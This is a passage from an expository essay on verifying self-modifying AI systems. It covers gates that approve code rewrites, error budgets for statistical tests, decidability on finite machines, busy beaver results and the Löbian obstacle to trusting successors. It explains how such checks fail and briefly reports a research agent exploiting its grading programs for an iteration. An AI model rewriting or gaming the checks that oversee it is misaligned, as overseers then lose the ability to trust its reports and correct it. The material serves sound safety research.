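Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the one below and stores that level's rules as data. One of these rules defines what it means to apply something to arguments. The gate accepts a change only if it is a conservative extension, meaning that it gives behaviour to expressions that had none and leaves all other behaviour unchanged. In the original language, "(+ 1 2)" gives 3, and "(2 3 4)" is meaningless because 2 is not a function. A proposed rule treats a number in the function position as multiplication, so "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The gate accepts this rule, and "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. The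 gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no valid proof that the change is a conservative extension.

A conservative extension of a conservative extension is also a conservative extension of the original system, so by induction, programs from before the first change keep their results after any number of changes. This also means that nobody can correct an old result through this gate. If the original rules got division wrong, a repair would change what existing programs output, and the gate would reject it. The proof doesn't establish that the new behaviour is useful or harmless.

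The system can change the gate's criterion, but only if the change passes another gate one level up. Everyone still has to trust the small core of the proof checker.

### Does some part have to stay fixed?

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that full self-modification undermines itself. The part of the system that carries out a change must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change". A system that never changes that part isn't fully self-modifying, but if it changes that part too, nothing is left to establish that the later system is still the same one.

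The formal argument represents the update U, the tests D that distinguish the system's features, and the system's description of itself R as operations on the system's state. UR − RU is zero when U and R commute, meaning that the order in which the system updates and describes itself makes no difference. If R is built from D and operations that commute with U, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. So when an update doesn't commute with the tests, the description carried forward from before the update will usually differ from the one the system gives afterward, unless the terms cancel.

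Some safety properties may still survive. For example, a system could replace its whole test suite at every rewrite without any version containing an instruction to open a network connection. Perrier accepts that the algebra alone doesn't exclude such constants, but thinks typical ones will fail.

Staying fixed "for the duration of change" is also a much weaker requirement than staying fixed "forever". A system with two copies of its updating software can use copy A to replace copy B, then use the new B to replace A. One copy stays fixed during each change, but none of the original text remains at the end. Perrier lists the Gödel machine among the designs that keep a fixed background for their proofs of benefit, although Schmidhuber allows it to rewrite everything, including its axioms and its searcher, except the hardware and a few parts of memory reserved for the hardware.

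By contrast, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the recursion theorem to construct a self-modifying program that can reach any other program through finitely many rewrites. Every region of its code, including the kernel, changes along some path. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every rewrite. The paper adds that a stricter evaluator limits which paths the system takes but not which programs are reachable "in principle". That is the wrong emphasis for safety, because if the evaluator enforces an invariant, the system will never reach a program that violates it.

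The induction requires a *property* to persist, but the code can change. Suppose a proposed rewrite replaces the gate with a faster one. The old gate can accept the replacement if there is a proof that the new gate accepts nothing the old one would have rejected. If every replacement meets this condition, every later gate is at least as strict as the first, even if they share no code. A more permissive gate, perhaps one with additional axioms, is harder to justify because there must be some reason to believe that the extra rewrites it accepts are safe.

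Most engineers don't let a system modify the check that approves its rewrites. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), AI agents rewrite the tools and methods they use to prove theorems, but they can't edit the software that runs Lean and determines whether a proof counts. An agent's own report of success doesn't affect the result.

### Gates that sometimes make mistakes

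Systems that modify themselves in practice, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, usually rely on tests instead of proofs, and tests make mistakes. Suppose a gate has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous rewrite, and it faces 1,000 dangerous rewrites independently. The chance that it stops all of them is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

With 10,000 dangerous rewrites, the chance that the gate blocks them all falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the attempts never end, a gate with any constant error rate above zero will eventually fail.

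The chance of a failure can stay small forever if the gate gets stricter quickly enough. Let the chance of wrongly accepting the nth dangerous rewrite be 0.001/n². The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent, and

0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.00164.

So the chance of ever failing is under 0.17 per cent, even over infinitely many attempts. This total is an error budget, divided among the attempts in ever smaller shares. By the thousandth attempt, the gate is allowed only a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

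Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turn this into a procedure for accepting rewrites. The system fixes a candidate, reserves part of the error budget δ for it, then compares it with the current version on fresh test cases. The kth attempt might get δ/[k(k+1)], which sums to δ over all attempts. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of *ever* accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

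A smaller allowance requires more evidence. Suppose δ is 5 per cent, a candidate is truly better by one percentage point, and the gate should have a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Under the simplest test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 236,000 comparisons are enough on the first attempt, 631,000 on the thousandth and 994,000 on the millionth. The number keeps growing with further attempts, but slowly. They also prove that under certain conditions, including a fixed cap on the number of yes-or-no observations per attempt, such a gate will almost surely accept only finitely many rewrites.

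The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the budget is worthwhile. In 2,000 simulated runs of a program that adjusted its method for calculating integrals, a quick screening test alone let through at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The budgeted gate let through none, but used about 8.9 times as much computation. An ordinary test with a constant 5 per cent error allowance also let through none, and used slightly less computation than the budgeted gate.

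In a set of artificial tasks, the budgeted gate made a mistake in at most 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for the ordinary test. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided were accepting changes that made no difference. It also rejected more real improvements, so it ended with lower performance than the ordinary test in every setting. That loss could be worth accepting if the wrongly accepted changes were dangerous rather than useless.

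### Is testing doomed in the long run?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that no gate of the testing kind can keep the total risk finite and still accept infinitely many good rewrites. The gate is a classifier: it measures some features of a rewrite and accepts or rejects on that basis. Safe and dangerous rewrites overlap in these features, so making the gate stricter also blocks more of the safe ones. At each step,

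chance of accepting a safe rewrite ≤ C × (chance of accepting a dangerous one)^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If the chance on the right falls like 1/n² or any other power of n with a finite sum, then the chances on the left have a finite sum as well, under a condition on how far the two distributions differ.

Suppose a single safety reading follows a bell curve for both safe and dangerous rewrites, and the average for safe ones is one standard deviation higher. For the gate to accept only one dangerous rewrite in a million, its threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the dangerous average. That is 3.75 above the safe average, so only about 87 safe rewrites in a million pass. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a proof-based gate that accepts half of the safe rewrites and no dangerous ones.

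The main theorem assumes that the two distributions stay the same over time and that the system's parameters vary continuously. It doesn't cover error rates that shrink more slowly than these powers but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), although the calculation for a finite number of proposals still applies to them. Scrivens also excludes cases where safe and dangerous rewrites can be told apart perfectly.

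Nearly all of this result comes from the overlap, which more evidence can reduce. Suppose the overlap comes from random noise in the reading, and the gate takes 23 independent readings of each rewrite instead of one. The averages are then √23, or about 4.8, standard deviations apart. With the same error rate, the gate accepts about 517,000 safe rewrites in a million, slightly more than the proof-based gate. This fits what Wu and colleagues found about capped evidence. More readings won't help if a dangerous rewrite behaves exactly like a safe one in every test.

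The contrast between classifiers and proofs is also less sharp than Scrivens makes it. His proof-based gate starts from a robot controller that engineers have verified, whose path stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit can shift the path by at most L, then any controller within m/L of the original is safe, and the gate accepts exactly those. A classifier that used distance from the original as a feature could make the same decisions. The proof shows that this feature separates the accepted controllers from the dangerous ones, since no dangerous controller lies within m/L of the original. The theorem does not apply to this classifier because it depends on an overlap between safe and dangerous controllers, and there is none within that distance.

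This gate can accept infinitely many changes, but every accepted controller stays within m/L of the starting point. To go further, engineers have to verify a new starting point. Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and all 50 test changes inside the permitted distance were safe. But Scrivens estimated L from sampled changes and applied a safety factor, so it was not a proved bound.

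### Changes to what the gate measures

An error budget covers only the errors it was calculated for. Wu and colleagues require that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget remains. If the system changes what counts as an improvement, the old guarantee no longer applies, and resetting the budget would allow another δ of error each time.

A rewrite can also change the conditions under which the gate checks the next one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a shrinking error allowance with a correction for this effect, and its agent rejects a change when in doubt. Each statistical component has a published guarantee, but the paper does not prove that the combination is safe when the system under test also writes the proposals. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues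 (2026) study agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools but not the underlying language model. They derive a validation rule for adopting such changes reliably, and find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far the agents can improve.

The evaluator may be wrong. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own supporting software but can't read its hidden grades or change how it is graded. Even so, two grading programs written by its human operator were exploitable for a full iteration before the operator fixed them.

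## Evidence from finite computers and very small machines

The undecidability proofs do not apply to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A closed machine with n bits, counting its registers and disk, can be in at most 2^n different states, so within 2^n steps it must return to an earlier one and start to repeat.

Every long-run question about such a machine is therefore decidable. An observer can run a copy for 2^n steps. By then the copy has been in every state it will ever reach, so if it hasn't done X, it never will. To find out whether it does X infinitely often, the observer can run it for another 2^n steps and watch for X, since those steps take it around its final loop at least once. The observer needs n bits for the copy and about n more for a counter, so the machine can't use this method on itself.

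The objection that real computers are finite is correct, but finiteness makes prediction practical only for tiny machines. A 40-bit machine has about 1.1 trillion states, and a computer that does a billion steps a second can run through them in 18 minutes. A machine with 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text, has about 10^301 states. Running through them at a billion billion steps a second would take 10^283 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Many machines would start to repeat sooner. If the successor of each state were picked at random, a 1,000-bit machine would typically repeat after about 4 × 10^150 steps, which is still far too many to run.

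Those figures only rule out prediction by brute force. A program that counts upward through all 2^1000 values is trivial to predict, although nobody could run it to the end.

### Shortcuts

A short text can describe a system with a huge number of states by giving a starting state and a small circuit that computes the next state from the present one. The question of whether such a system ever reaches a given state, called "reachability", is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly.

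The counting method shows that reachability is in PSPACE. The translation starts from any program that solves a problem in limited memory. The program's memory contents become the state, its instructions give the circuit, and "it has answered yes" is the state to reach. A fast method for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, but that depends on P ≠ PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Gumbau Mezquita treats the question as unsettled in 2026. He also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some safety specifications cannot be checked in less than exponential time. That claim is too strong, because P ≠ PSPACE would not rule out a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which for 1,000 bits is about 10^30 steps instead of 10^301.

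His example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions and is decidable in principle, though far too large to search. But complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the board, so they don't apply to the single 8 × 8 game. He calls chess on N × N boards PSPACE-complete, which is right only if the rules limit the length of the game. Without a limit, the problem is harder still, and mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve it.

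Proofs of that kind depend on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 and which needs no unproved assumption. The argument resembles the one about halting, with a clock added:

1. Suppose a predictor R correctly determines, for every program p and number T, whether p will print 1 within T steps when its input is T. Suppose also that R needs at most T/100 steps.
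2. Write a program q that takes T as input and runs R on q's own text and T.
3. If R's answer is "yes", q stops without printing anything. If the answer is "no", q prints 1.
4. For large T, q finishes well before step T, because R took only T/100 steps. So R is wrong about q.

So no method can predict the behaviour of every program T steps ahead in much less than T steps. Simulation takes roughly T steps plus some overhead, so it is close to the best a general method can do. As in Syrakos's thousand-step example, the proof doesn't rule out a predictor that takes longer than T steps.

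The argument also doesn't cover machines with only n bits of memory, because R might need more memory than they have. For those machines, the belief that there is no fast general method still depends on P ≠ PSPACE.

Neither result shows that any particular system is hard to predict. For example, the program that starts at 2 and adds 2 at every rewrite holds 2 + 2T after T rewrites, which anyone can calculate immediately, even for T = 10^50.

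The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. A version of the time hierarchy argument proves that some programs are irreducible in the sense that no other program can compute their answers for all inputs much faster. Wolfram claims more broadly that nearly every process that isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other process can, so irreducibility should be common in nature and in very simple programs. This broader claim is a conjecture, and it can't be proved as stated because "obviously simple" is too vague.

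The best evidence that very simple systems can be hard to predict is Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. But a system that can carry out any computation may still be easy to predict from some starting states. Under Rule 110, for example, a row of zeros never changes.

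### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and growing hardware

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the verifier's limits remain even when hardware is finite. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and first-order logic is the standard language for talking about objects and their relations.

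The proof turns a Turing machine M into a sentence describing a grid, with time along one side and the tape along the other. The sentence is true if the first row is M's starting position, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M has halted in some row. Some finite structure makes the sentence true exactly when M halts, because a run that halts fits in a finite grid. A procedure that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify each machine that never halts, and no procedure can do that.

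Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check any fixed finite structure. He argues that a safety guarantee must hold for whatever configuration the system turns itself into next, and therefore for all finite configurations at once. Whether the second requirement follows from the first depends on the hardware.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that can never have more than N bits, because there are only finitely many configurations to check. The check may still take too long to be practical, for the reasons already given.

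Now suppose the system can buy another memory chip whenever it runs out of memory. It is finite at every moment, but no fixed n guarantees that it will repeat a state within 2^n steps. It can run any program M and do harm if M halts, so predicting whether it will do harm is undecidable again. This follows directly from the halting problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem adds nothing here, and it also covers finite structures that this system would never build.

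The theorem also does not rule out proofs that cover all sizes. One can prove that every finite queue has a last person without checking the queues one by one. Similarly, an invariant can guarantee that a program never opens a network connection, no matter how much memory it acquires.

### Every machine with five states

The general theorems don't establish how hard it is to predict ordinary small systems. The busy beaver project tests this by examining every machine of a given small size. These machines don't rewrite their rules, but that doesn't matter much, since a fixed machine can run a self-modifying program stored in its memory.

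Each machine is a Turing machine with a tape of cells, all 0 at the start, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or halts the machine. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols takes before halting. Machines that run forever don't count, so finding S(n) requires determining which machines never halt.

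A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, with 21 choices for each, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. Most of them are duplicates. The researchers start with an almost empty table, run the machine until it needs a missing entry, and then make one copy for each way of filling it in. This avoids separately listing tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses. The researchers also count machines that differ only in the names of their states as one.

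*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration determined whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 machines halts. This proved that S(5) = 47,176,870, the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. The collaboration completed the proof in 2024 in the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq.

The work relied on deciders, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts but may stop without an answer. The simplest run the machine for a while and look for a configuration that repeats exactly, or for a pattern that repeats while moving along the tape. Others look for an invariant, a set of tape configurations that the machine starts in, can never leave, and never halts in.

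Most of the machines that halt do so early, and the proof had to simulate only 183 machines for up to 47 million steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the champion, the machine that runs longest before halting, in September 1989. Proving that every machine that outlasts it runs forever took another 35 years.

If a five-state machine starts on a blank tape and hasn't halted after S(5) = 47,176,870 steps, it never will. Knowing S(5) therefore lets us determine whether any such machine halts. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, the same method would solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

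| States | Longest run that halts | Undecided machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 107 | 0 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 0 |
| 6 | Unknown | 608 |
| 7 | Unknown | 15,743,264 |

The counts of undecided machines come from BusyBeaverWiki, the project's own site. The six-state figure is for 30 October 2026 and leaves out machines that would be decided by deciding another on the list. The February version of BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) gives a January figure of 1,314. AI systems have solved many of the recent cases, written formal proofs for others, and redone older work. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Anthropic's model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the four-state proof with no human help beyond the prompt.

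### Six states

The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). The value of a tower of about eight tens is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. A contributor known as mxdys found the machine in June 2025.

Nobody could simulate even a tiny fraction of that run, which comes from a specification with twelve entries. Researchers can still predict how it ends by proving rules of the form "from any tape of this shape, the machine eventually reaches a tape of that shape", and then applying each rule in a single step.

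Antihydra, another six-state machine, is the opposite case. Its behaviour reduces to a few lines of arithmetic, and nobody knows whether it halts. As BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* explains, the machine in effect keeps a number h, which starts at 8, and a counter c, which starts at 0:

1. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1.
2. If c is now −1, halt.
3. Otherwise add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and go back to step 1.

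The first eight values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and the corresponding counter values are 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, h has taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

Suppose each value were odd or even with equal chance, as if by the toss of a coin. Let P(c) be the chance that the counter ever reaches −1 from c. Then

P(c) = ½P(c−1) + ½P(c+2),

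and the solution that fits is P(c) = r^(c+1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At the start, with c = 0, this gives a 62 per cent chance of halting. Three even numbers later c is 6, and the chance has fallen to about 3 per cent. Researchers have now followed the rule for 2^38 rounds, and c is above 2^37, which puts the chance below 1 in 10^(28 billion).

Contributors to the project call such a machine "probviously" non-halting. The estimate has the same weakness as the coin-flip argument for the Collatz conjecture. A proof would need to bound how often the numbers in a sequence that grows like (3/2)^n are odd. This is close to Kurt Mahler's long-standing problem about the fractional parts of such numbers. The wiki still marked Antihydra as unsolved on 29 October 2026, and Brubaker writes in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that it seems out of reach of every known technique.

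Antihydra also shows that behaviour that looks random can still have enormous shortcuts. Each round takes a number of machine steps roughly proportional to h², so those 2^38 rounds cover a number of steps with about 97 billion digits. Greg Kuperberg found a further shortcut in the arithmetic. To jump t rounds ahead, his program multiplies the leading part of h by 3^t, and only the last t binary digits need closer treatment. Antihydra is therefore far from irreducible in Wolfram's sense. People can predict its behaviour extremely far ahead, but they still don't know whether it ever halts.

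By the same kind of reasoning, some other six-state machines, such as Lucy's Moonlight, will almost certainly halt, but nobody has been able to follow them to that point. Another has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting and a 3 in 5 chance of repeating a drifting pattern forever. These odds reflect only people's uncertainty, since the machine's specification determines which will happen.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

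For some machines, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle the question. Nearly all ordinary mathematics can be derived from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Build a machine that works through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's theorem a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine runs forever. It could prove that the machine halts only by proving something false. (Mathematicians usually add the axiom of choice, giving ZFC, but this makes no difference to which machines can be proved to run forever.)

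Researchers have competed to build this machine with fewer states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, presented one with 7,910 states, although it relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. Andrew Wade had reached 432 states by August 2025. The record then fell four times in October 2026, to 335 states on the 11th, 254 on the 13th, 230 on the 19th and 215 on the 21st. ChatGPT helped to find the machines with 254 and 230 states, and Claude helped to write formal proofs for the last three. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine was still the smallest on the list in early November.

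Part of the saving comes from replacing ZF with a more compact theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics, noted that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to have just one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms. In November theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on news of a 192-state machine, found with ChatGPT, that halts only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. This machine doesn't break the record, because ZF is stronger than New Foundations and can prove that the machine runs forever.

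If ZF is sound, it can't prove the value of S(215) either. Suppose it proved that S(215) = k. It could also prove, by a finite calculation, that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after k steps. ZF would then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, which it can't prove.

The proof for five states can be carried out in ZF, so the first value that can't be proved in ZF is in the range from S(6) to S(215). Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than S(20). Nobody has shown that the question of whether Antihydra halts can't be settled in ZF, and it may have an ordinary proof that no one has found.

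The number of states in a machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to determine whether the machine halts. Leng (2024) describes a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, describes a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Liu's list of AI-assisted results includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, so the 744-state machine will run forever. It is still unknown whether Antihydra, which has only six states, halts.

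## Proofs about whether a system can trust its successor's reasoning

ZF can't prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZF will run forever. A self-modifying system that acts only on proofs faces the same limit if it tries to build a successor that also acts on proofs. Before approving the successor, it has to show that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions. If both use the same proof system, it has to show that its own reasoning can be trusted.

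### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Someone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play as well as it does by making the predicted moves. A weaker player can't do that, but can still predict that the program will win. Similarly, a system that could predict every action of its successor would already be as smart as the successor. A system building a smarter successor therefore has to reason about it abstractly, from the successor's goals and how it chooses actions. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to imagine minds greater than one's own.

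The principle assumes that predictions must arrive in time to be useful. A slow system with a copy of the successor's code could work out what the successor will do in its first second by spending a thousand years on it, without being any smarter in the usual sense.

A proof that follows the principle must cover all of the successor's possible actions at once, with a claim such as "whatever it does will be safe", without first working out which action it will take. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), consider a system that treats its own future versions as ordinary parts of its surroundings. Such a system must justify leaving its code unchanged in the same way as any other choice of successor.

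### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a limit on what a proof system can establish about its own proofs. Let T be a consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic, and write Prov(A) for the statement "T proves A". The formula Prov(A) → A then says that if T proves A, A is true. Löb showed that T proves this formula only when it already proves A, so T cannot prove it for every statement A.

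His proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T also proves Prov(A), because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that Prov(A → B) and Prov(A) together give Prov(B), because two proofs can be joined into one.
- T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), which is the first fact carried out inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Logicians construct L in much the same way as the recursion theorem constructs a program that uses its own text. The proof then goes like this:

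1. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A.
2. T proves L → (Prov(L) → A), because of how L is built. By the first two facts, T also proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A).
3. Applying the second fact again, T proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
4. The third fact supplies Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). So T proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
5. Combining this with step 1, T proves Prov(L) → A.
6. But Prov(L) → A is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and by the first fact it proves Prov(L).
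7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then Prov(A) → A is equivalent to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying systems in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its relevant properties, which approve similar successors in turn, generation after generation. In a simplified version of their problem, a parent acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve a goal G, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule:

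1. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves that the successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G.
2. The parent can therefore prove that, whatever b the successor takes, "b achieves G" is provable in T.
3. To justify building the successor, the parent needs to know that b really does achieve G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T gives the step from "provable" to "true" only for statements that it already proves.

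Suppose the successor will control a door, and G is that the door is locked tonight. The successor can press "lock" or "unlock". The parent knows that the successor will press "unlock" only if it has a proof in T that unlocking the door leaves it locked. People can see that no such proof will exist, but to rule one out the parent would have to prove that T is consistent.

The parent could avoid this by predicting that the successor will press "lock", but that would violate the Vingean principle, and the parent couldn't make such a prediction about a successor much smarter than itself.

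Fallenstein and Soares studied the problem in a design with a safe default action, an untrusted program that suggests alternatives, and a checker that accepts a suggestion only with a proof in T that it does at least as well as the default. A designer who believes T's theorems can conclude that this design never does worse than the default. But an agent built this way can't use the same argument about a successor with the same design. If it could infer truth from provability for every possible suggestion, it could prove that every action was at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine has the same difficulty justifying a rewrite to another Gödel machine with the same axioms.

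The obstacle can appear even without a full successor. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own proof system. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine would act on. The machine knows that the assistant makes no mistakes, but it can infer from the report only that the statement is provable. To act on the statement, the machine has to get the whole proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

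Having the parent check each proof is tedious, but it works as long as the parent stays in charge. A successor that acts on its own, perhaps after the parent is gone, can't wait for those checks.

### Successors with weaker and weaker axioms

A proof system can include axioms stating that whatever a weaker system proves is true. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 with such axioms about T0, let T2 be T1 with such axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can then justify a successor that uses T6, which can justify one that uses T5, a pattern known as descending trust. Fallenstein and Soares note that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T0 and can justify no further successor.

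Each step down loses some theorems. For example, T1 proves that a machine searching ZFC for a contradiction will run forever, but T0 doesn't.

An agent that starts at an infinite level still gets only a finite number of rewrites. The system Tω combines T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent that uses Tω can justify a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses level one million, a million rewrites remain. Higher infinite levels only delay the choice, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that label such levels) is finite.

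The limit may not matter in practice. A designer could start at level 10^100, which takes only 101 digits to write down. An agent that dropped a billion levels a second would take 10^91 seconds to run out of levels. A more serious drawback is that no agent can justify a successor with axioms as strong as its own. It couldn't justify an independent backup copy of itself, or even its own decision to carry on unchanged, without first dropping to a lower level.

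### Chains of trust that never end

One apparent way to avoid running out of levels is to define a sequence of theories in which each T(n) contains Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and axioms under which whatever T(n+1) proves is true. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

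The theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Raising every index in a T(0) proof by one turns it into a T(1) proof. T(0) proves this too, so it proves that T(1) can prove whatever T(0) can, at least for statements that don't mention the indices. T(0) also proves that any such statement is true if T(1) proves it. It therefore proves that any such statement is true if T(0) itself proves it, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

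Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added a condition that prevents this. Proofs in ZFC can be coded as numbers. In their version, T(n) assumes that whatever T(n+1) proves is true, provided that n isn't the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each T(n) can prove that its own n meets this condition, so the assumption applies at every step. But raising the indices in every proof would require proving that no number codes such a contradiction, and PA can't prove that.

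The theories are now consistent, assuming that ZFC is, but they prove something false. T(0) proves that if no number coded a contradiction in ZFC, then T(0) would assert its own consistency and so be inconsistent. T(0) therefore also proves that some number does code a contradiction. An agent that used T(0) would be certain that the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC will halt.

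Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, fixed this by asking for less trust. In this chain, T(n) contains PA and only one extra axiom: if n doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent. The proof that the theories are consistent is short:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
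2. The extra axiom of T(n) then has no effect, so T(n) is just PA.
3. T(n−1) is PA plus "PA is consistent". T(n−2) is PA plus the statement that *that* theory is consistent, and so on down to T(0). ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T(0) is consistent.
4. Now step outside ZFC. If T(0) were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction. By step 3, it would then prove its own consistency, which is possible only if it is inconsistent.

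If ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too. The later theories must also be consistent, because if T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) would prove both that T(n+1) is consistent and that it isn't. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and the theories are sound.

Consistency is enough to trust a theory's proof that a system never does X. If T(n+1) proved this but the system did X at step 500, then T(n+1) could also prove, by simulating 500 steps, that the system does X, so it would be inconsistent. An agent with a goal like "never destroy the world" can therefore approve successors indefinitely if it can calculate what happens in the world up to any given time.

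Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent that maximises total reward when later rewards count for less. Suppose the rewards at successive steps can be at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After t steps, at most 1/2^t remains to be earned. Plan A then earns at least as much in total as plan B if, for every t and s,

A's reward up to step t + 1/2^t ≥ B's reward up to step s.

If the rewards can be calculated exactly, each comparison is a finite calculation. "A is at least as good as B" can then be restated as "none of these comparisons ever fails". This is another "never" claim, so the agent can trust a successor's proof of it.

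Each theory proves everything that the next one does, and more. But Fallenstein also shows that their strength, as measured by proof-theoretic ordinals, can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

### How much trust an endless chain can carry

The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless chain of theories in which each proves the next consistent. According to Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered that it could, even if all the theories are sound extensions of PA. They also proved that there is no computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves that *every* theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

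*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a proof for a weaker base theory, and the same argument works for PA. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists.

1. Reason in PA plus D, and take a sequence of this kind. Its first theory, T(0), is consistent and proves that T(1) is consistent.
2. T(0) also proves that the sequence from T(1) onwards still has the required PA proof, because that takes only a finite check.
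3. So T(0) proves D. Since T(0) is consistent and contains PA, PA plus D must be consistent.
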